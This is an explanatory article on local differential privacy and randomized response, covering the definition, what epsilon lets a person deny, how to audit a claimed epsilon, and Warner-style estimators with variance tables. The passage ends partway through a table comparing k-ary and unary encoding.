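# Local differential privacy and randomized response: what is guaranteed and why learning becomes less accurate

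## The setting: who holds the data and who is trusted

Local differential privacy is a rule for collecting data from people who do not trust the collector. Each person randomizes their own data before anyone else sees it, and any report they send must be almost as likely under any other data they might have held. The collector can still estimate averages over a large group, because the collector knows the odds used in the randomization and its effects largely cancel when many people report. For the same number of people, these estimates are noisier than estimates from raw data, and some patterns that a collector could find in raw data become practically impossible to find.

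Suppose a health department wants to know what share of a city's adults used an illegal drug last year. It needs only one number, but to get it, interviewers ordinarily have to ask people a question that many would rather not answer. Some will refuse and others will lie. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner attributed this to modesty, fear of seeming bigoted, and reluctance to tell secrets to strangers. Refusals and lies both distort the figure, and the department can seldom tell by how much. Interviewers usually respond by trying harder to win people's confidence. Warner expected only limited gains from this on some questions, because people are wary of seeing a confidential statement on a sheet that has their name on it. The alternative was to let people give answers that reveal less, even to the interviewer.

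Businesses face the same problem. *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Evfimievski, 2002) gives the example of a shop that wants to know the age and income of customers likely to buy DVD players. The shop needs only a model of its customers as a group, but the usual way to build one is to collect every customer's personal details, which is far more information than the model contains.

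### Central and local trust

One solution is to find a collector whom everybody trusts. In this *central model*, people give the collector their true data. The collector computes the true result, adds random noise and shows outsiders only the noisy version. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues use this model in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), where a trusted server holds the database and users send it queries. Noise is needed even if the server gives out only totals. Dinur and Nissim had already shown that a user who can ask for any totals they like can combine the answers to reconstruct almost the whole database, unless each answer carries noise of at least the order of √n, where n is the number of people.

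NIST, the US standards agency, draws the central model with a privacy barrier between the collector and the analysts. People don't have to trust the analysts, but they do have to trust the collector to keep the data safe, use it as promised, and add the noise. In exchange, the results are as accurate as differential privacy allows, because the collector can add the least noise possible. NIST also notes that people often want differential privacy because they distrust the collector.

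In the *local model*, people keep their own data, randomize it on a phone or laptop (Warner used a spinner), and send only the result. The collector receives n randomized reports, so a thief who copies the entire database gets no raw data. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that someone who intercepts a report on its way also sees only the randomized version. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, describe the model as a setting in which people do not trust even the statistician.

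Evfimievski notes a less obvious difference in timing. A census office that randomizes its records before publishing them already has the full records, so it can choose noise that preserves particular averages or correlations. A collector in the local model has to fix the procedure before any data arrives.

In 2025, Apple described a system it was using in which each device adds the noise itself. To learn what people commonly request when generating custom emoji, Apple randomly polls devices about whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. A device may return the true signal, or a randomly selected one for another fragment or for no match. According to Apple, hundreds of people must use the same term before it becomes discoverable, Apple cannot see any particular device's signal, and the reports include no IP address or account identifier. Only users who opted in to sharing analytics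 take part. The description gives no value for the strength of the privacy guarantee, so an outsider cannot judge from it how much protection each person gets.

The central and local models are the two extremes of trust. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) also lists a distributed model, in which people spread their trust over several parties.

### The definition

Differential privacy gives "reveals little about any one person" an exact meaning by comparing two databases. Let z be a list of n entries, one per person, and let z′ be the same list with one person's entry replaced by something else, no matter what. Let A be the randomized procedure that turns a list into an output. In the form that Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, use, A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair z and z′ and every set S of possible outputs,

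Pr[A(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(z′) ∈ S].

So replacing one person's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. Since z and z′ can be swapped, it also cannot make any outcome less likely by more than that factor. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The allowed factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 20 at ε = 3. At ε = 0, each outcome would be equally likely whatever the data, so the output would be useless.

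The probabilities in the inequality come only from the procedure's own coin tosses. The inequality does not depend on how common any kind of entry is or on what an outsider already knows. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues assume that the entries are random draws from a population when they analyze accuracy, but the privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible list.

The definition compares the ratio of probabilities for every outcome because a small total change in probability does not guarantee privacy. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a collector who picks one person at random and publishes that person's entry in full. Changing one entry in the list shifts the probabilities of the outputs by only 1/n in total, which looks negligible for large n, yet every possible output exposes somebody. Bounding the ratio rules this out, because the output that shows person i's true entry has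 probability 1/n under z and zero under a z′ in which that entry is different, and no finite ε allows that.

The local model needs no new definition. A local randomizer R is a differentially private procedure whose database has exactly one entry, the data of the person who runs it. Any two values u and u′ that the person might hold then count as neighboring databases, and the condition becomes

Pr[R(u) = w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(u′) = w]

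for all u and u′ and every possible report w. Although the formula has hardly changed, it is a far harder condition to live with. In the central model the other n − 1 people provide cover, and a little noise on the total is enough to blur one person's part in it. A local report has to look much the same whatever the person's data are, so it can carry only a little information about them. Randomized response, in which people give their true answer with a known probability and another answer otherwise, is the simplest procedure that achieves this. When one person reports several times, the values of ε add up, and Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call a procedure ε-local only if each person's total stays within ε.

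Adding a lot of randomness does not guarantee that a randomizer meets the condition. In an example of Evfimievski's, ten million shoppers each have a basket of 10 items from a range of 10,000. The randomizer keeps each item with probability 20% and otherwise swaps it for a random one. Suppose 1% of baskets contain three particular items and another 5% contain two of them. After randomization, roughly 814 baskets contain all three, and about 800 of those contained them originally. A collector who sees the trio in a report can therefore be 98% sure that the shopper bought all three, up from 1% before seeing the report. A basket with the trio produces a report with the trio 0.8% of the time, while a basket with at most one of the three items does so less than about once in ten million times. The ratio of these probabilities is above 70,000, so the randomizer satisfies the inequality only for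 ε above 11.

### Sampling error

Even with honest answers and no privacy protection, a survey can only estimate the proportion π of a population that would truthfully answer yes. The collector draws a simple random sample of n people, with every member of the population equally likely to be chosen at each draw, and uses the fraction who answer yes as the estimate.

The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. A single score has variance π(1 − π), which is at most 1/4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n scores has variance nπ(1 − π). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance π(1 − π)/n. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √(π(1 − π)/n), so error normally shrinks as 1/√n. In an evenly divided population, the standard deviation is 0.05 with 100 people and 0.025 with 400, so halving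 the error takes four times as many people.

Errors from lying do not average out as more people are surveyed. In one of Warner's cases, 60% of the population belong to the group in question but a tenth of those members deny it, so the survey average settles around 54%. With 1,000 people, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points and the error from lying is 6. Interviewing a million people would still leave the 6-point error. This was the argument for randomizing answers, since a collector can average away noise with known odds but not evasion of unknown size. The argument depends on people cooperating more fully once they have the protection, which Warner treated as an empirical question. Choice of participants can cause the same kind of fixed error if the people who opt in differ from those who don't.

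Noise added for privacy increases the variance of an estimate, and it does so more in the local model than with a trusted collector. Dwork and colleagues show that a trusted collector can publish a count of yes answers with ε-differential privacy by adding one draw of Laplace noise (a symmetric, sharply peaked distribution) of scale 1/ε. This works because one person can change the count by at most 1, and shifting the distribution by 1 changes its density anywhere by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise has standard deviation √2/ε however many people there are, so dividing the count by n to get a proportion reduces it to √2/(εn). In the local model, each person could add an independent draw of the same noise to their own 0 or 1. When the collector averages the n responses, the noise in the average has standard deviation √2/(ε√n).

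With n = 10,000, ε = 1 and an evenly divided population, the sampling error is 0.005. The central noise is 0.00014, which is negligible by comparison. The local noise is 0.014, nearly three times the sampling error, and the two together come to 0.015. The collector would need 90,000 people to bring this total down to 0.005. Local noise and sampling error shrink at the same rate as more people are added, so the local noise never becomes negligible beside the sampling error, whereas the central noise does. A better randomizer than this one would reduce the difference in accuracy between the local and central models but not eliminate it.

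### Where the idea came from

Warner gave a procedure in 1965 but no general measure of privacy. Computer scientists took up randomization again around 2000 to mine customer data, and they tried several measures, such as the width of the interval in which a collector could place the true value. In 2002 Evfimievski still considered the right measure an open question. *Limiting privacy breaches in privacy preserving data mining* (Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant, 2003) proposed that any report be at most γ times as likely under one input as under another, a worst-case condition that requires no knowledge of how the data are distributed. This limits how far a report can change anyone's beliefs. For example, if γ is below 19, no report can raise the probability of a statement about a person from 5% or less to 50% or more (Gehrke, *Statistical Privacy For Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*).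 With γ = e^ε, the condition is the local inequality given above. In 2006 Dwork and colleagues extended it to any exchange between a user and a database, under the name ε-indistinguishability, and noted that the 2003 condition was a special case. Mike Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", which appeared in print soon afterwards. In 2008 Kasiviswanathan and colleagues set out the local model of learning, where the collector wants a rule for predicting something about new people, and proved that the learnable rules are exactly those that a collector could find from approximate averages alone.

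### What the collector has to decide

The first question is whether people would trust a collector with their raw data, because such a collector can get much more accurate results from the same number of people. If there is no such collector, somebody has to choose ε, which Dwork and colleagues treat as a matter of policy. We can calculate how much accuracy is lost at a given ε, but mathematics can't determine which value is right. Somebody also has to choose the randomizer and the correction that the collector applies to the reports, and work out whether enough people can be found.

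The collector also has to define a record, which is everything about one person that the guarantee covers. It could be a single answer or everything on someone's phone. A collector who wants a predictive rule has to learn it from averages, and for some rules there is no workable way to do this. Follow-up questions that depend on earlier reports can help a great deal with learning, but Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that going back to people is costly and sometimes impossible, for instance at a polling booth. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for NIST, arranges such considerations in a pyramid and describes common pitfalls, which it calls privacy hazards. The decisions also constrain each other, so a collector who widens the record from one answer to a hundred and keeps ε the same has to accept more noise in each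 answer or find more people.

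## What the guarantee lets a person deny

Suppose a man answers the health department's drug question through a local randomizer, and his phone reports "yes". If an official sees the report and asks whether he used the drug, he can reply that the randomizer sometimes turns a true "no" into a "yes". The local inequality limits how weak this reply can be. Whatever he reports, any other data he might have held would have produced the same report with at least 1/e^ε times the probability that his actual data would. Duchi and colleagues call this a type of plausible deniability. How convincing the reply is depends on ε and on what the official already believed.

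### How far one report can move the odds

Take any statement about a person's data, such as "used the drug last year", and let p be the probability an observer gives it before seeing the report. The odds are then p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the observer who sees report w should multiply these odds by

Pr[w if the statement is true] / Pr[w if the statement is false].

Many different data values may make the statement true. In that case the top of the fraction is an average of Pr[R(u) = w] over those values, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is, and the bottom is a similar average over the values that make the statement false. Every term in the top average is at most e^ε times every term in the bottom one, so the same limit holds for the averages. One report can therefore raise the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, and by symmetry it can't lower them by more than that. In terms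 of probability, the observer ends up at no more than

p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

Suppose the official thought there was a 1% chance that the man used the drug, which is odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 0.1, a "yes" can raise the odds to 1.105 to 99, or a probability of 1.1%. At ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), it can raise them to 3 to 99, or 2.9%. At ε = 8, it can raise them to 2,981 to 99, or 97%.

A "yes" is easier to deny when ε is smaller. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people used the drug, and a randomizer reports each person's true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = ln 3 that probability is 3/4, so about 750 users and 24,750 non-users report "yes", and a "yes" is weak evidence that any one of them used the drug. At ε = 8 the randomizer gives the wrong answer only about once in 3,000 times. Nearly all the users report "yes", but only about 33 non-users do, so those non-users would be hard to believe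 if they denied using the drug.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A 1% belief can rise to | A 50% belief can rise to | Smallest average error in telling two inputs apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| ln 3 | 3 | 2.9% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% | 0.03% |

These limits are equivalent to differential privacy. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves that any procedure that keeps observers within these limits for every possible p must satisfy the inequality. The observer in that proof already knows everyone else's entry in a central database and is trying to learn whether one particular person is in it. The algebra is the same for a local report, where there are no other entries to know.

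Kazan and colleagues show that ε limits the absolute rise in the probability that someone finds a person out, as well as the ratio. Some critics of differential privacy object that a ratio is the wrong thing to limit, because people care about the absolute rise. The largest possible rise is (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which occurs when the observer's initial belief is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). This is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 27 points at ε = ln 3 (from 37% to 63%), and 96 points at ε = 8 (from 1.8% to 98.2%).

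### Telling two inputs apart

The guarantee also limits how often anyone can be right about a person's data, which is a way to read it without assigning any prior probabilities. Suppose a tester knows that a person holds either u or u′ and has to decide between them from the report. Let a be the probability that the tester gets it wrong when the truth is u, and b the probability of getting it wrong when the truth is u′. The reports that lead the tester to choose u have total probability 1 − a under u and b under u′, so the local inequality gives 1 − a ≤ e^ε · b. In the same way, 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a. Adding the two and rearranging gives

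(a + b)/2 ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε).

Blind guessing has an average error of 50%. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, point out that for ε up to 1/4 no test can have an average error below 43%. They also show that the randomizer in the example above, randomized response for a yes/no question, has an error of exactly 1/(1 + e^ε), so no stronger limit follows from the inequality alone.

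The two inequalities also limit tests whose two error rates differ. An employer who wrongly accuses at most 5% of non-users can catch at most 5% × e^ε of users, which is 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 15% at ε = ln 3. At ε = 8, the inequalities would allow a test that catches nearly all users.

### Background knowledge, later processing and repeated reports

The odds bound holds for every p, whether the observer's starting belief came from gossip, a stolen file or knowledge of everybody else's answers, because the randomizer's coin tosses are independent of all of these. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, gave the first explicit version of this guarantee for observers with arbitrary side information, and credited the idea to Dwork and McSherry. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies such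 results to the 2020 US census, allows the attacker to know every detail of the procedure except the random bits, and to believe that different people's data are related.

Side information alone can still do a lot of harm. At ε = ln 3, a report can raise an observer's confidence from 90% to 96%, but most of that confidence came from the side information.

Later processing can't weaken the guarantee. Suppose the collector converts each report w into some result g(w), perhaps by cleaning it, merging it with other files or training a model on it. The probability of a particular result is the sum of the probabilities of all the reports that lead to it. Changing the person's data changes each term by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the sum by at most the same factor. This argument holds only if the processing has no access to the raw data beyond the report.

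Several reports from the same person weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. If the person tosses fresh coins each time, the probability of a sequence of reports is the product of the separate probabilities, so the bounds on the ratios multiply and their exponents sum to ε₁ + … + ε_k. This stays true if the collector picks each question after seeing the earlier reports.

The ε values of repeated answers add up, and the odds can grow exponentially with the total. If someone answers the drug question ten times at ε = ln 3 and every report is "yes", the odds rise by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, and an observer who started at 1% is now 99.8% sure. This is the worst case; five "yes" and five "no" reports would cancel out. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, criticize differential privacy for this exponential decline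 in protection, with total ε in practice reaching the tens or hundreds. But they concede that no other privacy model performs better under repeated releases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits what a person's own report reveals about them, but observers can learn about people in other ways, including from facts about the population. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, anyone who knows that a woman smokes will raise their estimate of her risk, whether or not she took part. *Randomization Resilient To Sensitive Reconstruction* (2012) treats this kind of inference as an attack. In its example, an adversary wants to discover which disease Bob, a 30-year-old man, has. The adversary uses the randomized records of people who match Bob's age and sex to estimate how common each disease is among them, and finds that practically all of them have the same one.

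Near and colleagues argued in the 2023 draft of their guidelines that nobody can prevent all such inferences and still learn anything useful from statistics. They favor a narrower standard, under which access to the data should reveal about a person only what someone could have learned without that person's data. Bob's case meets this standard if the group is large, since the estimate would have been almost the same without him. This is a good answer for Bob when he is deciding whether to take part, but a less satisfactory one for whoever decides whether the study should happen at all, because the finding can harm Bob even if he doesn't take part.

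Reports from relatives and contacts can also reveal a person's data. Suppose four people in a household always catch an infection together, and each sends one report at ε = ln 3. If all four reports are "yes", the odds that any one of them is infected can rise by a factor of 3^4 = 81, which raises an observer's estimate from 1% to 45%. Each person has kept within the agreed ε, but the four reports together reveal far more about each member than one report could. Kazan and colleagues mention contagious disease as a case where treating people's records as independent may be unreasonable.

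The local inequality compares two people who both send a report, so it doesn't hide that someone took part. If only patients of an addiction clinic receive the questionnaire, any reply identifies the sender as a patient, however much noise it contains. Some versions of the central definition do hide participation, because they compare a database with a person's entry to one without it. In the local model, the collector would have to conceal who sent what by other means, or ask a group so broad that taking part reveals nothing.

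The guarantee applies to the procedure as designed, which the software may not follow. An observer who can predict the coin tosses in a yes/no randomized response knows which answers are true and can recover the data exactly. The draft by Near and colleagues compares writing such software to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and advises using existing libraries. It also warns that a leak of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. In the local model, such a leak would come from the person's own device.

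### Whether "deniability" is a fair word at large ε

At any finite ε, no report rules out any input, so in a literal sense a person can always deny any particular input. In *Connecting Randomized Response, Post-Randomization, Differential Privacy and t-Closeness via Deniability and Permutation*, Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2018) start from this and measure how much room for denial is left, using entropy, the observer's remaining uncertainty in bits. In their example ε is 2, and a report has probability 0.739 under one answer and 0.1 under the other. An observer who considered the two answers equally likely becomes 88% sure of the first, which cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.53. They conclude that ε = 2 does not seem to give enough privacy. Randomized response at ε = 8 would leave the same observer with about 0.004 bits.

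A survey can make denial even harder by the way it uses its ε. *On the Risks of Collecting Multidimensional Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) considers surveys in which each person answers one randomly chosen question out of several, using the whole ε for that answer. This makes the answer more accurate, so an attacker who guesses the most likely true value is right more often.

The main defense of large values of ε is that a tester choosing between two known inputs is unrealistic. In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues at Apple and Stanford concede that under the testing interpretation the guarantee is "almost vacuous" when ε is much larger than 1. They consider systems in which phones send updates to a shared machine-learning model. An onlooker, such as a company employee, sees the updates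 and wants to reconstruct something complicated, such as a photograph, but knows little about each user. In one of their calculations, the data are a random direction in d dimensions, and for ε up to roughly d any ε-private report is, on average, far from the true value. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) also finds that a large ε can protect against reconstruction if the target has many dimensions and the adversary is very uncertain about it.

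The odds bound shows why this can be right. If a million values are equally likely, an observer starts with odds of 1 to 999,999 on the true one, and a report at ε = 8 can raise its probability to at most about 0.3%. If the observer had started at 1%, the same report could raise the probability to about 97%.

But complicated data also contain simple facts. A photograph may show whether someone is in a hospital bed, and an observer may start with a fair idea of whether they are. With ε = 8, the observer could become nearly certain. A particular randomizer may reveal much less, but the value of ε doesn't establish this, so someone would have to show it separately. Bhowmick and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that a small ε is essentially the only effective protection against a powerful outside adversary, so they would add a second, central layer of differential privacy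 to their scheme.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that this defeats the purpose. A formal privacy model was attractive because nobody would have to test each data release for leaks. If the guarantee becomes meaningless at large ε, somebody has to test after all. They extend the argument to every ε above zero, because only ε = 0 makes the inputs perfectly indistinguishable. That goes too far, since an observer whose confidence can't rise from 50% to more than 52.5% learns very little, and nobody needs a test to establish that.

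*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes the developers of differential privacy as saying that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". It also cites US Census Bureau experiments in which a larger ε still protected against an attack. Both can be true, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. For a yes/no question, "deniability" seems a fair word up to about ε = 1 and a doubtful one at 2, and it is misleading at 8. For large data that is unfamiliar to the observer, the word can remain fair at much higher values, provided whoever uses it says what the observer is trying to find out and how much the observer already knows.

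### Choosing, explaining and auditing ε

There is no agreed method for choosing ε. According to *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), guidance has consisted mainly of catalogs of the values that others have used, which may not be safe. The draft by Near and colleagues describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, and the protection from larger values as less clear. When NIST released the final guidelines in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said that there was "no simple answer" and that organizations had to balance privacy and usefulness each time.

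A more principled way to choose ε is to decide first how much an observer may learn. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) start from how many times more likely an adversary already thinks a sensitive fact is for participants than for non-participants. The data holder draws up a risk profile, which limits how much the published result may multiply each possible starting ratio. In their example, the limit is tenfold for adversaries who think the fact much less likely for participants, twofold for those who see no difference, and up to fivefold for those who think it much more likely. The data holder converts each limit into a value of ε and uses the smallest.

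They work in the central model and have to assume that the adversary's beliefs about everyone else don't depend on whether this person took part or what their data are. That assumption can fail in small datasets or when people's data are related.

For a single local report, if the odds may rise by a factor of at most B, then ε can be at most ln B. Suppose a collector decides that a report should not raise a 50% probability above 75%, or a 1% probability above 10%. The first limit allows the odds to rise by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 11, so ε can be at most ln 3 if both are to hold. The collector has to justify the 75% and the 10%, and may have to lower them if people will report more than once.

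The same percentages help explain ε to the people whose data it protects. In an example from Kazan and colleagues, employees rate their manager under ε = 0.1. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee gave a bad rating, the manager's estimate after seeing the results will still be between 48% and 52%. Employees can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing what a logarithm is.

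People often can't work this out because real deployments often do not fully disclose their guarantees, as *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports. Of the twelve experts interviewed for that paper about what a standard privacy label should contain, four thought it very important to show ε to the general public, four somewhat important, and two not important because it is so technical. They agreed most on disclosing the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. Without the unit, ε can mislead. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) explains that organizations can report a smaller ε without adding any noise by changing other parts of the definition, and adds that companies analyzing their own customers' data may be tempted to do so.

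Outsiders can also use the error rates above to test a claimed ε. An auditor runs the randomizer many times on each of two inputs, u and u′, and an attacker guesses which input produced each report. Suppose the attacker guesses u in 60% of the runs on u and in 10% of the runs on u′, so 1 − a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. Since 1 − a ≤ e^ε · b, the true ε must be at least ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. If the collector claimed ε = 1 and the auditor made enough runs to rule out chance, the claim is false.

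*Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) introduced one such tool, LDP-Auditor, and examined how its results vary with the randomizer and the number of possible answers. *KV-Auditor* (2025) extends auditing to key-value data and attributes possible leakage beyond the stated ε to subtle mistakes in the mathematics or code.

Auditing a large ε takes many runs. At ε = 8, the best attacker on a yes/no question makes a mistake only about once in 3,000 runs, so the auditor needs tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate with any precision. An estimated ε far below the claimed one may mean that the randomizer is more private than its designers proved or that the auditor's attack was weak.

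## Running randomized response and correcting for the noise

Suppose the health department runs its drug survey with randomized response at ε = ln 3. Each respondent can use two coins to randomize their answer in private, and the department can then correct for the noise with simple arithmetic.

1. The department computes p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the probability that a person reports the true answer, and announces it. At ε = ln 3, p is 3/4.
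2. Each person tosses two coins out of sight. If both land tails, they report the opposite of their true answer. Otherwise they report the true one.
3. The department finds the share s of reports that are "yes".
4. It estimates the true share of drug users as (s − (1 − p))/(2p − 1).

A user reports "yes" with probability p and a non-user with probability 1 − p, so a "yes" is p/(1 − p) times as likely from a user as from a non-user. A "no" is more likely from a non-user by the same factor. With the p from step 1, this factor is exactly e^ε, the largest the definition allows. A higher p would exceed that limit, and a lower one would add noise that the chosen ε doesn't require.

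Warner's interviewees had a spinner that pointed to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise, and they said only whether it pointed to their own group. Warner noted that people could instead make a true or false statement about their group, as the spinner directed. The two versions are statistically identical, but Warner thought they might feel quite different to the person answering. A p of 0.2 works as well as 0.8, because a collector who knows that people give the wrong answer four times in five can reverse the answers. At p = 1/2, the answers carry no information about anyone's group.

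### The correction and its variance

Let π be the true share of users. Users make up π of the sample and report "yes" with probability p, and non-users make up 1 − π and report "yes" with probability 1 − p. The expected share of "yes" reports is therefore

πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1).

Solving for π gives the formula in step 4. At p = 3/4, the expected "yes" share is 25% if nobody used the drug and 75% if everybody did, so a 100-point range in drug use becomes a 50-point range in "yes" answers. The correction subtracts 25 points and doubles the result, which on average gives exactly π, whatever π is.

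Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people surveyed used the drug. About 750 users and 2,250 non-users report "yes", which is 30% of the sample and three times the true rate. The corrected estimate is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 10%.

Doubling also doubles the random error in s. The variance of s is s(1 − s)/n, where s now stands for its expected value, and dividing s by 2p − 1 divides the variance by (2p − 1)². Multiplying out s(1 − s) gives p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)²π(1 − π), so the variance of the estimate splits into two parts:

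π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²) = π(1 − π)/n + e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

The first part is the sampling variance of a survey with honest direct answers. The second part comes from the coins and doesn't depend on π. In the example, the first part is 0.09/10,000 and the second is 0.75/10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.92 percentage points, against 0.30 for honest direct answers. An approximate 95% interval runs from 8.2% to 11.8%, compared with 9.4% to 10.6% for honest direct answers.

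| ε | p | Expected "yes" share | Correction multiplies by | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 48.0% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 40.2% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| ln 3 | 0.75 | 30.0% | 2 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.5% | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 11.4% | 1.04 | 0.33 |

*10,000 people, true share 10%. Honest direct answers would give a standard error of 0.30 points.*

At ε = 0.1, the standard error is as large as the share the department wants to measure, and about one survey in six would produce a negative estimate. Warner mentioned estimates outside the range from 0 to 1 but considered them a remote possibility in large samples, which is true only if ε is not too small. A collector can replace a negative estimate with zero, but averaging many estimates treated this way gives too high a figure, because the downward errors no longer fully cancel the upward ones.

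Randomized response is also more accurate than having each person add Laplace noise to their own 0 or 1. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the noise from randomized response has a standard deviation of 0.96 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise.

### When the noise is worth it

Warner's example uses p = 0.75 and an evenly divided population. The variance is then exactly 1/n, so a standard deviation of 5 percentage points requires 400 people. A conventional survey would need 100 if they all told the truth. Warner considered it more relevant to compare randomized response with a survey in which some people lie, and drew up tables for 1,000 interviews. Each entry is the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) of the randomized estimate divided by that of the direct one, so randomized response is more accurate where the ratio is below 1.

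| Who lies when asked directly (60% are in group A) | p = 0.6 (ε = 0.41) | p = 0.7 (ε = 0.85) | p = 0.8 (ε = 1.4) | p = 0.9 (ε = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of A | 5.45 | 1.36 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10% of A | 1.62 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 30% of A | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5% of A and 5% of B | 18.25 | 4.54 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

In the last row, the direct survey is more accurate throughout because the lies in the two groups nearly cancel, leaving a bias of only one point. If each group were half the population, the lies would cancel completely, and at p = 0.6 the ratio would be 25.

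The ratios also depend on how many people the department interviews, since a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias. With 10% of A lying and p = 0.6, Warner's ratio falls from 1.62 to 0.84 when the sample doubles to 2,000. Randomized response becomes the better choice roughly when n exceeds e^ε/((e^ε − 1)²b²), where b is the bias of the direct survey. If evasion would bias the direct survey by 2 percentage points, the threshold is about 1,900 people at ε = ln 3 and 250,000 at ε = 0.1.

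The tables assume that everybody answers truthfully under randomized response, at every p. In *The Randomized Response Technique*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Hochberg, Stutts and Reinfurt (1976) describe the choice of p as a compromise between a value low enough that people cooperate and one high enough that the sample needn't be enormous. With p near 1, they write, a respondent may feel that "the deck is loaded against him". Their three pilot studies in highway safety did not succeed, and they concluded that the technique needed much more field research before it could be of great value to their field. Under local differential privacy, p follows from ε, so a collector who raises p to reduce the number of interviews weakens the guarantee.

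### More than two possible answers

Often each person holds one of k possible values, such as the drug they used or their browser's home page. In *k-ary randomized response*, a person reports their true value with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and each of the other k − 1 values with probability q = 1/(e^ε + k − 1). The ratio p/q is e^ε, so the guarantee holds. To estimate the share of people with a particular value, the collector takes the share of reports that name it, subtracts q and divides by p − q.

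Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, worked out the variance of this and several rival methods. For a value that few people hold, the noise in the estimated share has variance of about

(e^ε + k − 2)/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

When k = 2, this equals the noise term from the yes/no case. For large k, it grows in proportion to k because a report can be any of k − 1 wrong values. At ε = 1 and k = 1,024, a person reports their true value with a probability of about 1 in 377.

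*Unary encoding* avoids this growth. Each person writes their value as a row of k bits, with a 1 in the position of their value and 0 everywhere else, and then randomizes every bit separately. A 1 stays a 1 with probability P, and a 0 turns into a 1 with probability Q. The rows of two people with different values differ in only two positions, so the likelihood ratio of any report is at most P(1 − Q)/((1 − P)Q), however long the row is. The collector chooses P and Q so that this bound equals e^ε. For each value, it calculates the share of reports with a 1 in that position and corrects it as before, with P and Q in place of p and q.

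Warner had already suggested a similar method for estimating a five-class income distribution, in which each person gives five separate randomized answers, one about each class. Moving someone to a different class changes the true answer to only two of the five questions, so the total ε is twice that of a single answer, not five times.

If the randomizer treats ones and zeros alike, as Warner's would, then P = e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)) and Q = 1 − P. Google's RAPPOR system, which the company built into its Chrome browser, has a basic version that works in this way. Wang and colleagues found that a lopsided choice is better: P = 1/2 and Q = 1/(e^ε + 1). It may seem odd to throw away half of the true ones, but each row has a single 1 and k − 1 zeros. The estimate for a rare value suffers mostly from false ones sent by the many people who don't hold it, so it is best to spend the whole of ε on keeping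 the zeros. This gives a variance of

4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²),

which doesn't depend on k. It is four times the variance of yes/no randomized response, so the standard error is never more than double.

| ε | k-ary, k = 2 | k-ary, k = 32 | k-ary, k = 1,024 | Optimized unary, any k | k-ary is better up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 15.6 | 1.25 | k = 6 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 5.9 | 0.61 | k = 10 |
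| 2 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.27 | k = 24 |
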